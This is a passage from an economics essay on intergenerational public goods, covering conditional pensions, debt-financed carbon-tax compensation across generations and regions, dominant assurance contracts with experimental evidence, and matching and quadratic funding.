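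Rangel replies that having several equilibria gives reformers an opportunity. A constitution could rule out pensions without investment by requiring a minimum amount of spending on forward goods for every dollar spent on the elderly. Voters would accept the package if that amount did not exceed the median voter's surplus from the pension. Legislatures could also debate and vote on the two kinds of spending together. Rangel's separate proposal for a land tax creates the link through market prices.

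Lancia and Russo (2015), in *Public Education and Pensions in Democracy*, respond with a model that doesn't rely on punishment. Politicians in the model seek the votes of workers and retirees and ignore what past generations did. Workers support schools because a more productive workforce will be able to pay them larger pensions, and they know they will have the votes to claim those pensions when they are old. Lancia and Russo found only one equilibrium of this kind, and it includes both schools and pensions as long as retirees have enough political power.

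Workers get the highest combined return from pensions and schools when retirees have some power but not all of it. If retirees have no power, workers expect no pension and do not pay for schools. If retirees have all the power, they take the money for pensions and leave nothing for schools.

This version requires neither memory nor shared beliefs about punishment, but unlike Rangel's bargain, it can support only investments that raise wages in time for the payers' own retirement. That includes better schools but not protecting the climate of 2200.

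### Making decision-makers answer to the future

John proposes deliberately setting up a conditional pension for a small group of decision-makers. A lottery would choose an assembly of citizens under 40 to advise the government on behalf of future people. Thirty years later, a new assembly would judge how well that advice had served future people and set the first assembly's pension bonuses accordingly.

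The judges would also be waiting for a bonus from the assembly 30 years after them. They would therefore want to judge by standards the next assembly would approve, and that assembly would look ahead in the same way. John argues that this chain could extend the assembly's concern from 30 years to 60, and then as far as politics requires.

Young members matter here because they will live long enough to enjoy the bonus. John does not expect the young to be naturally more far-sighted. In a study of 305 Swiss referendums, 20-year-olds were only 10 per cent more likely than 80-year-olds to vote for the environment, and studies of patience with money show no consistent effect of age.

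The chain has the same weakness as Rangel's bargain: it rewards members for guessing what their successors will value. If each assembly expected the next to reward low taxes, they could all end up rewarding low taxes. A written mandate to serve future people would help coordinate expectations, and John thinks most members would take it seriously even without a bonus.

The bonus is also worth much less to members than its face value. At 3 per cent interest, $100,000 paid in thirty years is worth about $41,000 today, and members will get it only if a later government is willing to pay.

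The assembly would only advise, because John thinks governments tend to abolish future-oriented bodies that have too much formal power. Legislators would have to read and answer its reports, but voters would still decide whether to pay for what it recommended and would receive no bonus for doing so.

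## A carbon tax with compensation paid by future taxpayers

Conditional pensions reward workers decades after they invest, and only if the next generation agrees to pay. A government could instead tax carbon emissions, borrow to immediately compensate the people who bear the cost, and leave later taxpayers to repay the debt. If a better climate is worth more to later taxpayers than the repayments, every generation gains, even if all of them are strictly selfish.

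### An example with two generations

Suppose cutting emissions would cost each person alive today $1,000 in higher energy prices and save each person alive in sixty years $10,000 in climate damage. The population stays the same and the interest rate is 3 per cent.

The government borrows $1,200 per person and gives it to the people alive today. Workers buy the bonds with part of their savings and sell them to younger workers when they retire. Mainly Macro (2012), an economics blog, describes these sales to the young as the way debt passes a cost to later generations. After sixty years, the debt has grown with interest to about $7,070 per person, and the taxpayers alive then repay it.

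| Gain or loss per person | Alive today | Alive in sixty years |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax without compensation | −$1,000 | +$10,000 |
| Carbon tax and borrowing | +$200 | +$2,930 |
| Borrowing without the carbon tax | +$1,200 | −$7,070 |

Any compensation between $1,000 and about $1,700, the present value of the $10,000, would leave both generations better off. At an interest rate above 3.9 per cent, no such bargain would exist, because cutting emissions would return less than the ordinary investments savers could make instead.

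### How the future can pay the present

Goods made sixty years from now cannot be used today. Dolan (2020), in *Can a Carbon Tax Be a Generational Win-Win?*, quotes the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued in 1918 that an army can fight only with the weapons it has, however the state pays for them. By the same reasoning, a wind turbine built in 2057 cannot reduce emissions now, and future taxpayers cannot send money to people today.

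The $1,200 comes from today's savings. Savers who buy government bonds have less money to invest in factories and houses, so people alive today consume more, and later generations inherit a better climate but fewer of both. In effect, people alive today compensate themselves for cutting emissions by leaving less capital behind.

In the overlapping generations model of *Environmental tax policy and intergenerational distribution* (Bovenberg and Heijdra 1998), an environmental tax harms people who are already old when it begins and benefits the young and everybody born later, but the government can use bonds to share the gains with the old. Their follow-up, *Environmental Abatement and Intergenerational Distribution*, finds that when debt is used to share the gains more equally, natural capital, such as clean air, replaces some man-made capital.

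Foley (2007), in *The economic fundamentals of global warming*, argued that limiting warming has no real cost to the economy as a whole, because an economy in which people pollute for free is already wasting resources. Sachs (2014), in *Climate Change and Intergenerational Well-being*, questioned the usual view that the present must make sacrifices for the future. The philosopher John Broome and Foley (2016), in *A World Climate Bank*, proposed an institution that would use climate bonds to arrange the compensation.

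### Fifty-five generations

Sachs and four other economists, in *Making Carbon Taxation a Generational Win Win* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021), then estimated how much each generation might gain. They built a model of the world economy in which 55 adult generations are alive at the same time and care only about their own consumption. They looked for the carbon tax and transfers that would give every generation, living and unborn, the same percentage gain.

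With Nordhaus's estimates of climate damage, the best tax starts at $30 a tonne of carbon dioxide and rises by 1.5 per cent a year, reaching about $63 after fifty years. Without compensation, present generations lose the equivalent of up to 0.84 per cent of their lifetime consumption, while later ones gain up to 7.54 per cent. Dolan reports that if such a tax had begun in 2020, only people born in 2057 or later would have gained over their lifetimes.

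With compensation, everybody gains 0.73 per cent, or about $290 a year for somebody who spends $40,000. The government gives early generations up to 1.2 per cent of their lifetime consumption and takes up to 8.1 per cent from later ones. For example, people born in 2020 would receive 1.17 per cent, and people born in 2075 would pay 1.36 per cent. The government has to borrow because the payments to early generations exceed what the carbon tax raises.

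If climate damage is at the high end of the estimates, the best tax starts at $70, and every generation gains almost 5 per cent. In that case, later generations must pay much more. Kotlikoff and colleagues also found that waiting twenty years to begin would roughly halve the gains.

### Eighteen regions

Warming hurts some countries far more than others, which a world model with one carbon tax does not show. *Can Today's and Tomorrow's World Uniformly Gain from Carbon Taxation?* (Kotlikoff, Kubler and colleagues, 2021) therefore divides the world into 18 regions, each with 80 overlapping generations. It concentrates on a high-damage case in which warming would eventually cut world output by almost 17 per cent and India's by 44 per cent, but would benefit Russia and Canada.

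The tax that produces the largest equal gain starts at $87.50 a tonne. It limits the peak rise in temperature to 2.1 degrees, compared with 3.7 degrees without a policy.

| Policy in the high-damage case | Gain to people now alive | Gain to later people | Largest burden on any generation, as a share of lifetime consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains for everybody | 4.3% | 4.3% | 39.9% |
| All gains to later people | 0 | 7.7% | 38.2% |
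| No burden above 10% | 4.0% or slightly more | 4.0% to 35.6% | 10% |

Without transfers, the same approach to taxing carbon would leave some generations 18 per cent worse off and others 47.6 per cent better off. Equalising the gains requires the people who benefit most from a cooler climate to pay the most, so the heaviest burden falls on Indians born after 2200. The largest payments, about 15 per cent of lifetime consumption, go to people now alive in Russia, eastern Europe and former Soviet Central Asia, where industry relies heavily on fossil fuels.

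Capping the burden at 10 per cent reduces the gain of people alive today by only about 0.3 percentage points. Interest is much of the reason, because taxes collected in 200 years can fund very little compensation now. The cap leaves people in the worst-hit regions far better off. Indians born in 2285, for example, would gain 35.6 per cent instead of 4.3 per cent.

In this model, delaying the tax by twenty years reduces the equal gain from 4.3 to 2.8 per cent. Kotlikoff and colleagues wrote on the economics website VoxEU that announcing a tax for 2040 would also raise emissions in 2030 to 13 per cent above their level without any policy, because the owners of coal, oil and gas would hurry to sell before the tax began.

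### Whether later taxpayers would repay

Kotlikoff and colleagues accept that the usual commitment problem makes their equal-gains policy extremely unlikely to succeed. Indians today might agree to a contract that took 30 per cent of their descendants' consumption, but young Indians in 2120 would have no incentive to honour it. The 10 per cent cap is meant to make repayment more plausible, but does not make it enforceable.

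A default is less tempting when a country owes the money to its own citizens. In the two-generation example, the bondholders in sixty years are savers of the same generation as the taxpayers. Refusing to repay would spare the taxpayers at the savers' expense, and many people would belong to both groups. Dolan points out that a default would not harm people alive today, because they would have spent their compensation long before. Even after a default, later generations would have fewer factories and houses because people alive today had consumed more.

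But savers will buy the bonds only if they expect to be repaid. If nobody will want to hold the bonds in year 59, nobody should buy them in year 58, and so on back to the present. Investors lend to many governments for thirty years or longer, so this fear does not seem to prevent ordinary borrowing. It is a more serious obstacle when taxpayers in one country owe money to people in another, as they would in the 18-region model. Kotlikoff and colleagues suggest that a body such as the International Monetary Fund could issue the bonds and collect the taxes, but the IMF has no power to tax.

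Later governments could also keep replacing old bonds with new ones. Unless the economy grows faster than the interest rate, the debt then grows relative to income and leaves later taxpayers with a bigger bill.

Later taxpayers never consented to the debt, but they would not have consented to a hotter climate either, and if the estimates are right, they would prefer the debt. Broome helped to develop the idea but thinks it leaves an injustice in place. *Efficiency and future generations* (Broome 2018) argues that emitters wrong the people who suffer from their emissions, and that a Pareto improvement does not correct this wrong, because the victims would be paying the emitters to stop. *The Absurdity of Economists' Sacrifice-free Solutions to Climate Change* (Lawlor 2016) goes further and argues that promising a solution without sacrifice could harm both present and future generations.

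### Why selfish voters might take only the money

Voters' incentive to borrow without taxing carbon is a bigger problem than default. In the last row of the two-generation table, strictly selfish voters gain $200 from the carbon tax and the borrowing together, but $1,200 from the borrowing alone. Dolan compares the tax to spinach and the borrowing to dessert, and asks why a selfish majority would not just eat the dessert. Kotlikoff and colleagues model the effects of a policy but not how a government comes to adopt it, so nothing in their models makes voters choose the whole package.

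Dolan answers that the bargain is between people alive today. Some of them care about later generations and want a carbon tax but lack a majority. They can offer selfish voters a tax cut in return for support. The plan would then work only if the considerate minority were large enough to be pivotal and selfish voters could not pass a tax cut without its help.

A limit on public borrowing could have a similar effect if it made an exception only for compensation tied to a carbon tax. Selfish voters would then have to choose between the whole package, worth $200, and nothing. As with conditional pensions, the reward would depend on making the investment. But the same voters would gain even more by abolishing the limit, so the limit would have to be hard to change.

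Selfish voters need less compensation if they gain in other ways. A rise in asset prices like the one Karp and Rezai described could cover part of the cost to older people without any borrowing.

### Debt and investment

Heavy borrowing leaves savers with less to invest elsewhere, which makes capital scarcer and raises interest rates. In the high-damage case of the 18-region model, the long-run interest rate is 4.2 per cent with equal gains and 2.9 per cent with a carbon tax but no compensation. In the two-generation example, a rise in the interest rate from 3 to 3.5 per cent would increase the final debt from $7,070 to about $9,450 per person and reduce later people's gain from $2,930 to about $550.

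The gains that Kotlikoff and colleagues report already account for this effect. Borrowing also makes little difference to the climate in their model, where peak warming is 2.1 degrees with or without compensation. Dolan thinks later people can still do well with less total investment if more of it goes into clean energy and clean energy earns a higher return once climate damage is counted.

In the models, the government can take a fixed sum from each person of a given generation without changing how much anybody works. A real government would probably have to raise income or sales taxes, which discourage some work and spending, so later generations would lose more than the bondholders received.

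### Uncertain damage

How much future taxpayers should repay depends on how much climate damage they avoid, and estimates of that damage vary widely. According to the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the US government valued the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $7 or less during Donald Trump's first term and at $190 under Joe Biden. Much of the difference came from the discount rate. Kotlikoff and colleagues ran their 18-region model with four assumptions about damage, the mildest of which is close to Nordhaus's.

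| Peak loss of world output without a policy | First carbon tax, per tonne | Equal gain for everybody | Largest burden on any generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | $22 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| 7.9% | $39 | 1.4% | 14.6% |
| 13.0% | $66 | 3.0% | 28.8% |
| 16.7% | $87.50 | 4.3% | 39.9% |

Later taxpayers would pay for any mistake, because the living are compensated first. If governments borrowed on the worst assumption about damage from warming and the mildest proved true, some Indians would owe almost 40 per cent of their lifetime consumption, although warming would never have cost India more than 12 per cent of its output. Even with the 10 per cent cap, they would probably be worse off, since in the mildest case the best policy only reduces India's peak loss from 11.8 to 7.4 per cent.

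Governments could borrow less and compensate people only for their losses, which would leave later people a margin for error. In the two-generation example, the debt for exactly $1,000 of compensation would grow to about $5,890. Later people would still gain if the avoided damage were only $6,000 instead of $10,000.

### Countries that stay out

Compensation across generations does nothing to stop countries from free-riding. In the high-damage case, a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2017 causes about $112 of damage worldwide, including $22 in the United States, $29 in China and $11 in India. A selfish American government would therefore ignore about four-fifths of the damage.

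Kotlikoff and colleagues calculated what smaller groups of regions could achieve if each group taxed carbon according to its own members' losses and shared the gains equally.

| Who taxes carbon | Gain to members |
|---|---|
| Every region | 4.3% |
| Every region except China | 1.6% |
| China, the US, western Europe, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong | 0.9% |
| China alone | 0.3% |

None of the other groups tested gained anything. China matters most because it produced about 30 per cent of emissions in the model's starting year, 2017, and burns a great deal of coal. Taxes in some regions also lower the world price of fossil fuels, so regions without the tax burn more. If every region except China charged $100 a tonne, China's cumulative emissions would rise by 78 per cent. It would do less harm for China to join late than to refuse to join. If the other regions started immediately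 and China followed twenty years later, the equal gain would fall only to 3.8 per cent.

If a small country borrowed to compensate its own citizens for a carbon tax, its future taxpayers would inherit the debt without a noticeably better climate.

### What governments have tried

No government appears to have adopted the full scheme. Canada came close to adopting half of it. From 2019 it returned most of the money from its carbon charge on fuel to households, without borrowing, but it still dropped the charge for consumers in April 2025. Voters may not accept a carbon tax unless the compensation is large or very visible, and the 0.73 per cent in the main case of the 55-generation model is neither.

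A sovereign green bond is ordinary government debt, except that the government promises to spend the money on environmental projects such as railways and insulation. Poland issued the first in 2016, and France, Germany and Britain followed. Future taxpayers help to pay for projects that benefit them, but nobody receives compensation for higher energy prices, and a government can put the green label on spending it had already planned.

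The European Union's joint borrowing is the largest experiment of this kind. In 2020 its members agreed to borrow up to about €800 billion, mainly to recover from the pandemic, and required each country to spend at least 37 per cent of its recovery plan on climate measures. They had not agreed on most of the new revenue meant to repay the debt. The EU plans to finish repaying by 2058, when many of the people who received the money will still be paying taxes, so the debt shifts much less of the cost to people not yet born than in the models.

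## Assurance contracts: pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

An assurance contract lets people pay for a public good without a government, which carbon taxes and government bonds require. Each person pledges a sum of money, and the pledges bind only if the total reaches a target. Otherwise, everybody gets their money back. Most crowdfunding sites work this way.

In *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, the economist Tabarrok (1998) distinguished two reasons why people don't contribute. Suppose a river will flood a plain unless the residents build a dike six feet high. Some residents stay home because they expect too few others to help, which would waste their effort. Others stay home because they expect the dike to be built without them. A refund if too few people pledge removes the first reason. It removes the second only if work won't start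 until every resident has signed up, because then nobody can free-ride.

### A contract among ten people

Suppose a good costs $100 and is worth $15 to each of ten people. An organiser asks each of them to pledge $11 and will go ahead only if all ten sign. If they do, each gains $4 and the organiser keeps $10.

All ten signing is an equilibrium, since anyone who refused would lose the $4. But nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because a single signature changes nothing. If signing takes even a little trouble, people who expect others to refuse will refuse too.

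Letting people choose how much to pledge does not solve this. In a version that economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman studied in 1989, any set of pledges that adds up to exactly $100 is an equilibrium, as long as nobody pledges more than $15, because the project would fail if anyone pledged a dollar less. But ten pledges of zero are also an equilibrium. In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) note that theory rules out such failures only under strong assumptions about which equilibrium people will choose.

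Tabarrok's solution was to pay the signers a bonus if the contract fails. He called this a dominant assurance contract. With a bonus of $2, each person faces these choices:

| What the other nine do | Gain from signing | Gain from not signing |
|---|---|---|
| All nine sign | 15 − 11 = **$4** | $0 |
| At least one refuses | **$2** | $0 |

Each person now does better by signing, whatever the others do, so all ten sign. Their pledges fund the good, and the organiser never pays the bonus. Tabarrok compared this to deposit insurance, which can prevent bank runs without ever paying out.

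### When most of the benefit comes later

Suppose that only $5 of each person's $15 arrives during their lifetime, and the other $10 goes to people who live later. If nine selfish people have signed, the tenth would lose $6 by signing, and so refuses. The nine are content because each collects $2, but the organiser pays out $18 and the good does not go ahead. An organiser who foresees this will not offer the contract.

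Different terms would not help, because nobody will pay more than $5, so ten people will raise at most $50 towards a good that costs $100. A larger bonus would only make failure more attractive. Tabarrok proved that, when everybody's value is known, an organiser can profit from such a contract only if the good is worth more to the signers combined than it costs. The contract can therefore overcome free-riding among the living but cannot make future people pay their share.

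Signers do count later benefits that they can sell. The hundred landowners in the levee example could sign a contract that takes effect only if all of them sign, instead of holding a binding vote.

People who are mostly selfish can also make up the difference. The good in the example gives later people $100 in total. If each signer values a dollar for later people at 7 cents, that adds $7 to the $5 they receive themselves, so the good is worth $12 to them, more than the $11 they pledge. None of them would pay $100 for it alone, but under the contract their small concern for the future is enough because nine other people pay too.

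### Crowdfunding in the laboratory

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested failure bonuses on students at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each player learned privately what the project was worth to them, a random amount between 20 and 100. They could pledge as often as they liked and see the running total. Two projects were always open at once, often with different bonus rules. If a project reached 300, every player received what it was worth to them, including those who had pledged nothing.

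Some projects offered only a refund if they failed. Others added a bonus of 20 per cent of each player's pledge, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

| | Refund only | 20% bonus on all pledges | 20% bonus on early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that reached 300 | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall when a project failed | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Projects where one player could profitably close the gap | 65% | 94% | 89% |
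| Median time when this first happened | 88 seconds | 110 seconds | 58 seconds |
| Organiser's average profit if the project cost 273 | 15.4 | 3.1 | 16.4 |

When all pledges earned a bonus, most groups reached the point where a single player's pledge could decide whether the project was funded, but often with only ten seconds left. Players had little reason to hurry, since they would be paid even if the project failed. Paying the bonus only on early pledges left groups more time to raise the rest of the money and cost the organiser less. Cason and colleagues calculated that, with a margin of 10 per cent over the cost of the project, the early bonus would pay for itself.

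These results come from favourable conditions, since the projects were worth 600 to the group on average, twice what they cost, and the players could expect this. Even with the best bonus in the table, a third of projects failed. The success rate also fell under every rule, by about 0.9 percentage points a round, as players learned to wait until the last few seconds.

Liu and colleagues let groups of five to seven students fund up to six units of a good, each worth less to them than the one before.

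| Value of the unit to the group, compared with its cost | Success with refund only | Success with the best failure payment tried |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 80% | 95% |
| 1.8 times | 53% | 77% |
| 1.6 times | 13% | 45% |
| 1.4 times | 1% | 13% |
| 1.2 times | 0% | 5% |

The rules caused part of this fall, because a group could receive a unit only if it had funded all the earlier ones. The results are still discouraging for long-lived goods, because a good worth three times its cost is worth only 1.2 times its cost to the living if 60 per cent of the benefit goes to later people.

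Cason and Zubrickas showed in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017) that, in theory, a project always succeeds if the bonuses on offer do not exceed its net value. Tabarrok cited their experiment in Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) as evidence that the bonuses increase provision, but Liu and colleagues read the same results as showing no significant improvement except in some special conditions. In another experiment, described in Li, Chen and Liu's *Assurance payments on the coordination of threshold public goods provision*, failure payments did help, and the remaining failures came mainly from poor coordination, even when success was the only equilibrium.

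Donors may also be able to judge a project's quality by whether its organiser offers a bonus. An organiser with a weak project is more likely to have to pay the bonus, so organisers with strong projects are more willing to offer one. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2025) argue in *Signaling Quality* that this steers money towards better projects.

### A trial with hayfields

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Farmers in Rhode Island can help bobolinks, a grassland songbird, by delaying the hay harvest until the young have left the nest. *The Bobolink Project*, by Swallow, Anderson and Uchida, describes a two-year effort to raise money for such farmers by writing to residents of one town, with a refund if donations fell short.

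In 2014, researchers added failure payments in the same area, sending 2,000 letters, about a quarter of which were undeliverable. Some letters promised that if the project failed to raise enough for a ten-acre field, anyone who had pledged at least a set minimum of $40 or $60 would get a refund plus $20 or $40. Sixty-six people gave a total of $4,377. Liu and colleagues found that neither the payment nor the minimum made a significant difference to whether people gave, though they considered the sample too small for firm conclusions. An earlier report on the trial, *Using Assurance Contract to Encourage Private Provision of Ecosystem Services* (Liu and Swallow, 2015), found some evidence that the payments made online donors more likely to give.

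Some recipients told the researchers they had not expected such an offer. People are used to charities asking for money and may wonder why one would offer to pay them. Liu and colleagues suggest presenting the payment as a patron's thank-you for trying, much like the familiar offer to match donations.

In Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026), Tabarrok says dominant assurance contracts can produce "some types of public goods privately." The tests he cites are still laboratory experiments.

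### Thousands or millions of signers

A contract that needs every signature fails if one person is ill, careless or contrary. An organiser can allow for this by requiring, say, 90 per cent of people to sign, but then each person can hope to be among the other 10 per cent.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a model of this problem. The model was meant for owners of distant galaxies, but the arithmetic applies to any large group. Each of N people decides whether to sign without knowing what the others will do. If at least a fraction q of them sign, each signer pays $1 and the organiser spends qN dollars on the good. Each person values a dollar spent on the good as much as m dollars spent on themselves, so everybody gets a benefit worth mqN dollars, and signers end up a dollar worse off than free-riders.

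Forethought looked for an equilibrium in which everybody signs with the same probability. People will leave the decision to chance only if signing and not signing are equally good:

Pr(exactly qN − 1 others sign) × (mqN − 1) = Pr(at least qN others sign) × 1

The left side is the expected gain from being the pivotal signer, and the right side is the expected loss from paying a dollar when enough others have already signed.

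For example, 1,000 people might each be asked to pledge $1 under a contract with a 90 per cent threshold, when each values spending on the good at 1 per cent of spending on themselves. If the contract goes ahead, everybody receives at least $9 of value. The expected gain and expected cost of signing are equal when each person signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent. There is then about a 3.6 per cent chance that exactly 899 of the other 999 people sign, in which case one more signature triggers the contract. This gives signing an expected gain of 29 cents. There is about a 29 per cent chance that at least 900 others sign, in which case the contract would go ahead anyway. This gives signing an expected cost of 29 cents. (Forethought's page misprints the number of other people as 899.) The contract goes ahead only about a third of the time, although everybody would gain at least $8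 if it did.

In Forethought's second example, each of 100 million people would receive $900 of value for a dollar. The page lists the chance of success as 0.001 per cent, but solving its equation gives about 0.1 per cent, which is still low.

The contract fails because one person's signature almost never decides the outcome. Suppose people sign just often enough to give the contract a 50% chance of success. The number of signers would still vary by thousands by chance, so each person would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of casting the deciding signature. Multiplied by $899, that chance is worth 12 cents, while signing costs 50 cents on average, because signers pay a dollar if the contract succeeds. People therefore sign less often, until success is so unlikely that the expected cost of signing is almost zero.

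For an assurance contract to have an even chance of success, each person would have to gain about $13 per dollar contributed in a group of 1,000, and about $3,800 per dollar in a group of 100 million. On cautious assumptions, Shulman and Thornley's programme against catastrophic risk would return only $1.29 per dollar, so an assurance contract among 330 million Americans would have no realistic chance of funding it.

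### What a failure bonus adds

Forethought doubts that bonuses would change much. People free-ride because they hope the good will go ahead without them, and a bonus pays out only if it doesn't. But adding a 20-cent bonus to Forethought's equation suggests a larger effect, with the chance of success rising from a third to almost half in the group of 1,000, and from one in a thousand to about one in four in the group of 100 million. In a very large group, signing becomes a bet that pays 20 cents if the contract fails and costs a dollar if it succeeds, so people sign until the odds make that bet fair.

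The organiser takes the other side of that bet and, with 100 million people, would pay about $18 million in bonuses in three attempts out of four. After bonuses, the pledges would bring in an average of about $8.5 million per attempt, for a good worth $90 billion to the people who want it. The average is so small because, as Tabarrok showed in his own model, all of the organiser's expected profit comes from the chance that exactly the required number of people sign, and this chance shrinks as the group grows. When exactly that number sign, each of them is pivotal, and the good is in effect a private purchase.

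Laboratory groups are small enough for the bonus to help even when the contract doesn't need everyone to pledge. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a land-sale experiment in which a buyer needed several owners to sell and holdouts could earn more. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for willing sellers whose deal fell through had raised sales by 35 per cent and nearly doubled the number of deals that reached the threshold.

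### Naming the signers

Suppose the organiser picks 900 of the 1,000 people by lottery, publishes their names and goes ahead only if all 900 sign. Each of them is in the same position as the ten people in the first example. If the others sign, each gains $8 by signing and nothing by refusing, so all 900 signing is an equilibrium. A failure bonus would make signing the best choice whatever the others did. The other 100 people free-ride, but this does no harm.

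The names are not necessary for this kind of equilibrium. Tabarrok showed that when anyone may sign, any group of exactly the required size is an equilibrium. A signer who dropped out would lose $8, and an outsider who joined would lose $1. The contract in Forethought's model therefore fails because there are a vast number of possible groups of 900 and nobody knows which one to expect, not simply because people want to free-ride.

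A list of names solves that problem but makes the contract fragile again. If each named person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of refusing for no good reason, all 900 sign only 41 per cent of the time. With 90 million names, failure is practically certain.

Replacing each person who refuses would weaken the incentive to sign, because people would know that somebody else could take their place. The organiser could instead draw all 900 names again after a delay. Someone who refused would then have only a 1-in-10 chance of escaping the next list, a chance worth 10 cents, so they would do better to sign if the delay cost them more than that. Forethought gave less attention to schemes with several rounds and left open whether one could work.

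The organiser also has to know who values the good at more than the pledge. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, an online essay, gives this as the main reason such contracts are unlikely to raise much money. People have an incentive to hide that they value the good, since the organiser will leave anyone who seems indifferent off the list. Forethought extends this to people who can edit their own minds. They could actually stop caring about the good so that the organiser would leave them out, and everyone who cared would have a reason to do this. The organiser could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but people could try to edit their minds before the promise was made.

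### Can any voluntary scheme get everybody to join?

Saijo and Yamato (2010), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation in the provision of non-excludable public goods*, asked whether a better design could avoid these problems. Economists had already designed schemes that lead participants to pay a fair share of an efficient amount of a public good. Saijo and Yamato pointed out that people can decline to take part and still enjoy what the others provide.

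In one example, two people fund a good that can be any size, such as a park. If both join the scheme, the first pays 2, the second pays 3, and the park's size is 5. If one stays out, the other builds a smaller park alone.

| | Saved by staying out | Size of the park | Value lost from the smaller park | Net gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 2 | 3 instead of 5 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
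| Second person | 3 | 2 instead of 5 | 2.75 | 0.25 |

If either joins, the other does better by staying out, so both joining is not an equilibrium. Saijo and Yamato proved that the same problem affects a large class of schemes, including ones that are neither fair nor efficient.

The problem gets worse as the group grows. In one set of cases with two people, the one who would contribute least stays out if they put more than 50 per cent of their weight on private consumption rather than the public good. With ten people the limit is 2.9 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about 0.01 per cent, so practically anybody in that position would stay out.

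The result shows only that not everybody will join, so some people may still join and provide part of the good. It also assumes that people know one another's preferences and decide only once.

Most importantly, it applies to goods that come in any amount. Nishimura and Shinohara (2006) contrast it with research on all-or-nothing goods, where efficient equilibria exist. If half a dike is useless, one missing contributor can stop the whole project, so everybody who is needed has a reason to join. A single mission to deflect an asteroid is also all-or-nothing, whereas every tonne of emission cuts makes some difference. If one country refused to sign a climate contract, the others would still want to make some cuts, so their threat to do nothing would be hard to believe. Saijo and Yamato accept that a scheme could work if its designer could cancel the good unless everybody joined, but the designer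 would need enough power to stop people from providing it anyway.

They also acknowledge that people cooperate more than their theory predicts. In experiments that Cason, Saijo, Yamato and others ran in the early 2000s, players could stay out of a public goods scheme, but cooperation still emerged through what the researchers described as spiteful behaviour.

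## Donations: matching, quadratic funding and patient donors

Matching is another way to encourage voluntary giving. A large donor promises to add a dollar or more for every dollar others give, so each gift does more good.

### Does a match raise giving?

In August 2005, an American civil liberties charity wrote to 50,083 previous donors. Karlan and List varied the letters at random, as they report in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007). A third of them did not mention a match. The rest said a fellow member would add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar given, up to a limit.

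Offering a match raised donations per letter by 19 per cent and the chance that a recipient gave by 22 per cent, but larger matches raised no more than a $1-for-$1 match. Suppose the plain letters would have brought in $100. With a 1:1 match, recipients give $119, and the matching donor pays $119 to raise the extra $19. With a 3:1 match, the matching donor pays $357 for the same $19. People who give for the warm glow would behave like this.

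The match raised donations per letter by 55 per cent in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but had little effect in other states.

Later evidence is weaker. Karlan, List and Shafir (2011), in *Small matches and charitable giving*, wrote to nearly 20,000 previous donors and found only weak evidence that matches helped. Some offers could do harm, such as a match below 1:1 in a letter that suggested a gift of $75. Matches may also reduce later giving. Karlan and List cite a study of Zurich students by Stephan Meier, in which a 50 per cent match made students more likely to give, but those students gave less in the long run than students who had never had a match.

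A strictly selfish person would give only if the match were large enough. In the ten-player game, a giver gets back 20 cents per dollar, so giving pays only if the match exceeds 4:1. If 60 per cent of the benefit goes to later people, the giver gets back 8 cents and the match must exceed 11.5:1. With a thousand players and no later people, it must exceed 499:1. The ratio needed depends on how many people benefit, so the same ratio would not suit both a village hall and an encyclopedia.

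### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a formula that adjusts the match automatically. Vitalik Buterin is a founder of Ethereum, a blockchain, or shared digital ledger, with its own currency. Under quadratic funding, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

F is the project's funding and each c is one person's gift. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which a sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, with nothing from the sponsor.

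Let S be the sum of the square roots. Differentiating the formula shows that one more dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ dollars. With 100 equal donors, that is $100. A selfish donor keeps giving until the last dollar brings back exactly a dollar of personal benefit:

MBᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, so MBᵢ = √cᵢ/S

MBᵢ is what another dollar of funding is worth to that donor. The right-hand side adds up to S/S, or 1, over all donors, so their marginal benefits also add up to 1, the cost of another dollar of funding. This is Samuelson's rule, and selfish donors satisfy it without anyone having to ask them how much they value the good.

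The result assumes that donors act separately, that each extra dollar of funding does less good than the one before, and that donors ignore what the subsidy costs them.

### The unborn do not donate

The sum includes only people who can give. In the opening section's example, the efficient amount of funding was $4 million. With ten equal selfish donors, quadratic funding gives these results:

| Share of benefit that goes to later people | Project receives | Donors pay | Sponsor pays |
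|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million | $400,000 | $3.6 million |
| 60% | $1.6 million | $160,000 | $1.44 million |
| 90% | $400,000 | $40,000 | $360,000 |

When nine tenths of a project's benefit lies in the future, the project receives a tenth of the efficient amount, because its funding does not reflect the future benefit.

The sponsor could correct this by multiplying every award by ten, which would restore the full $4 million in the last row. But the sponsor would have to know how much of the benefit goes to later people, and anyone could then give a dollar to their own project and receive ten.

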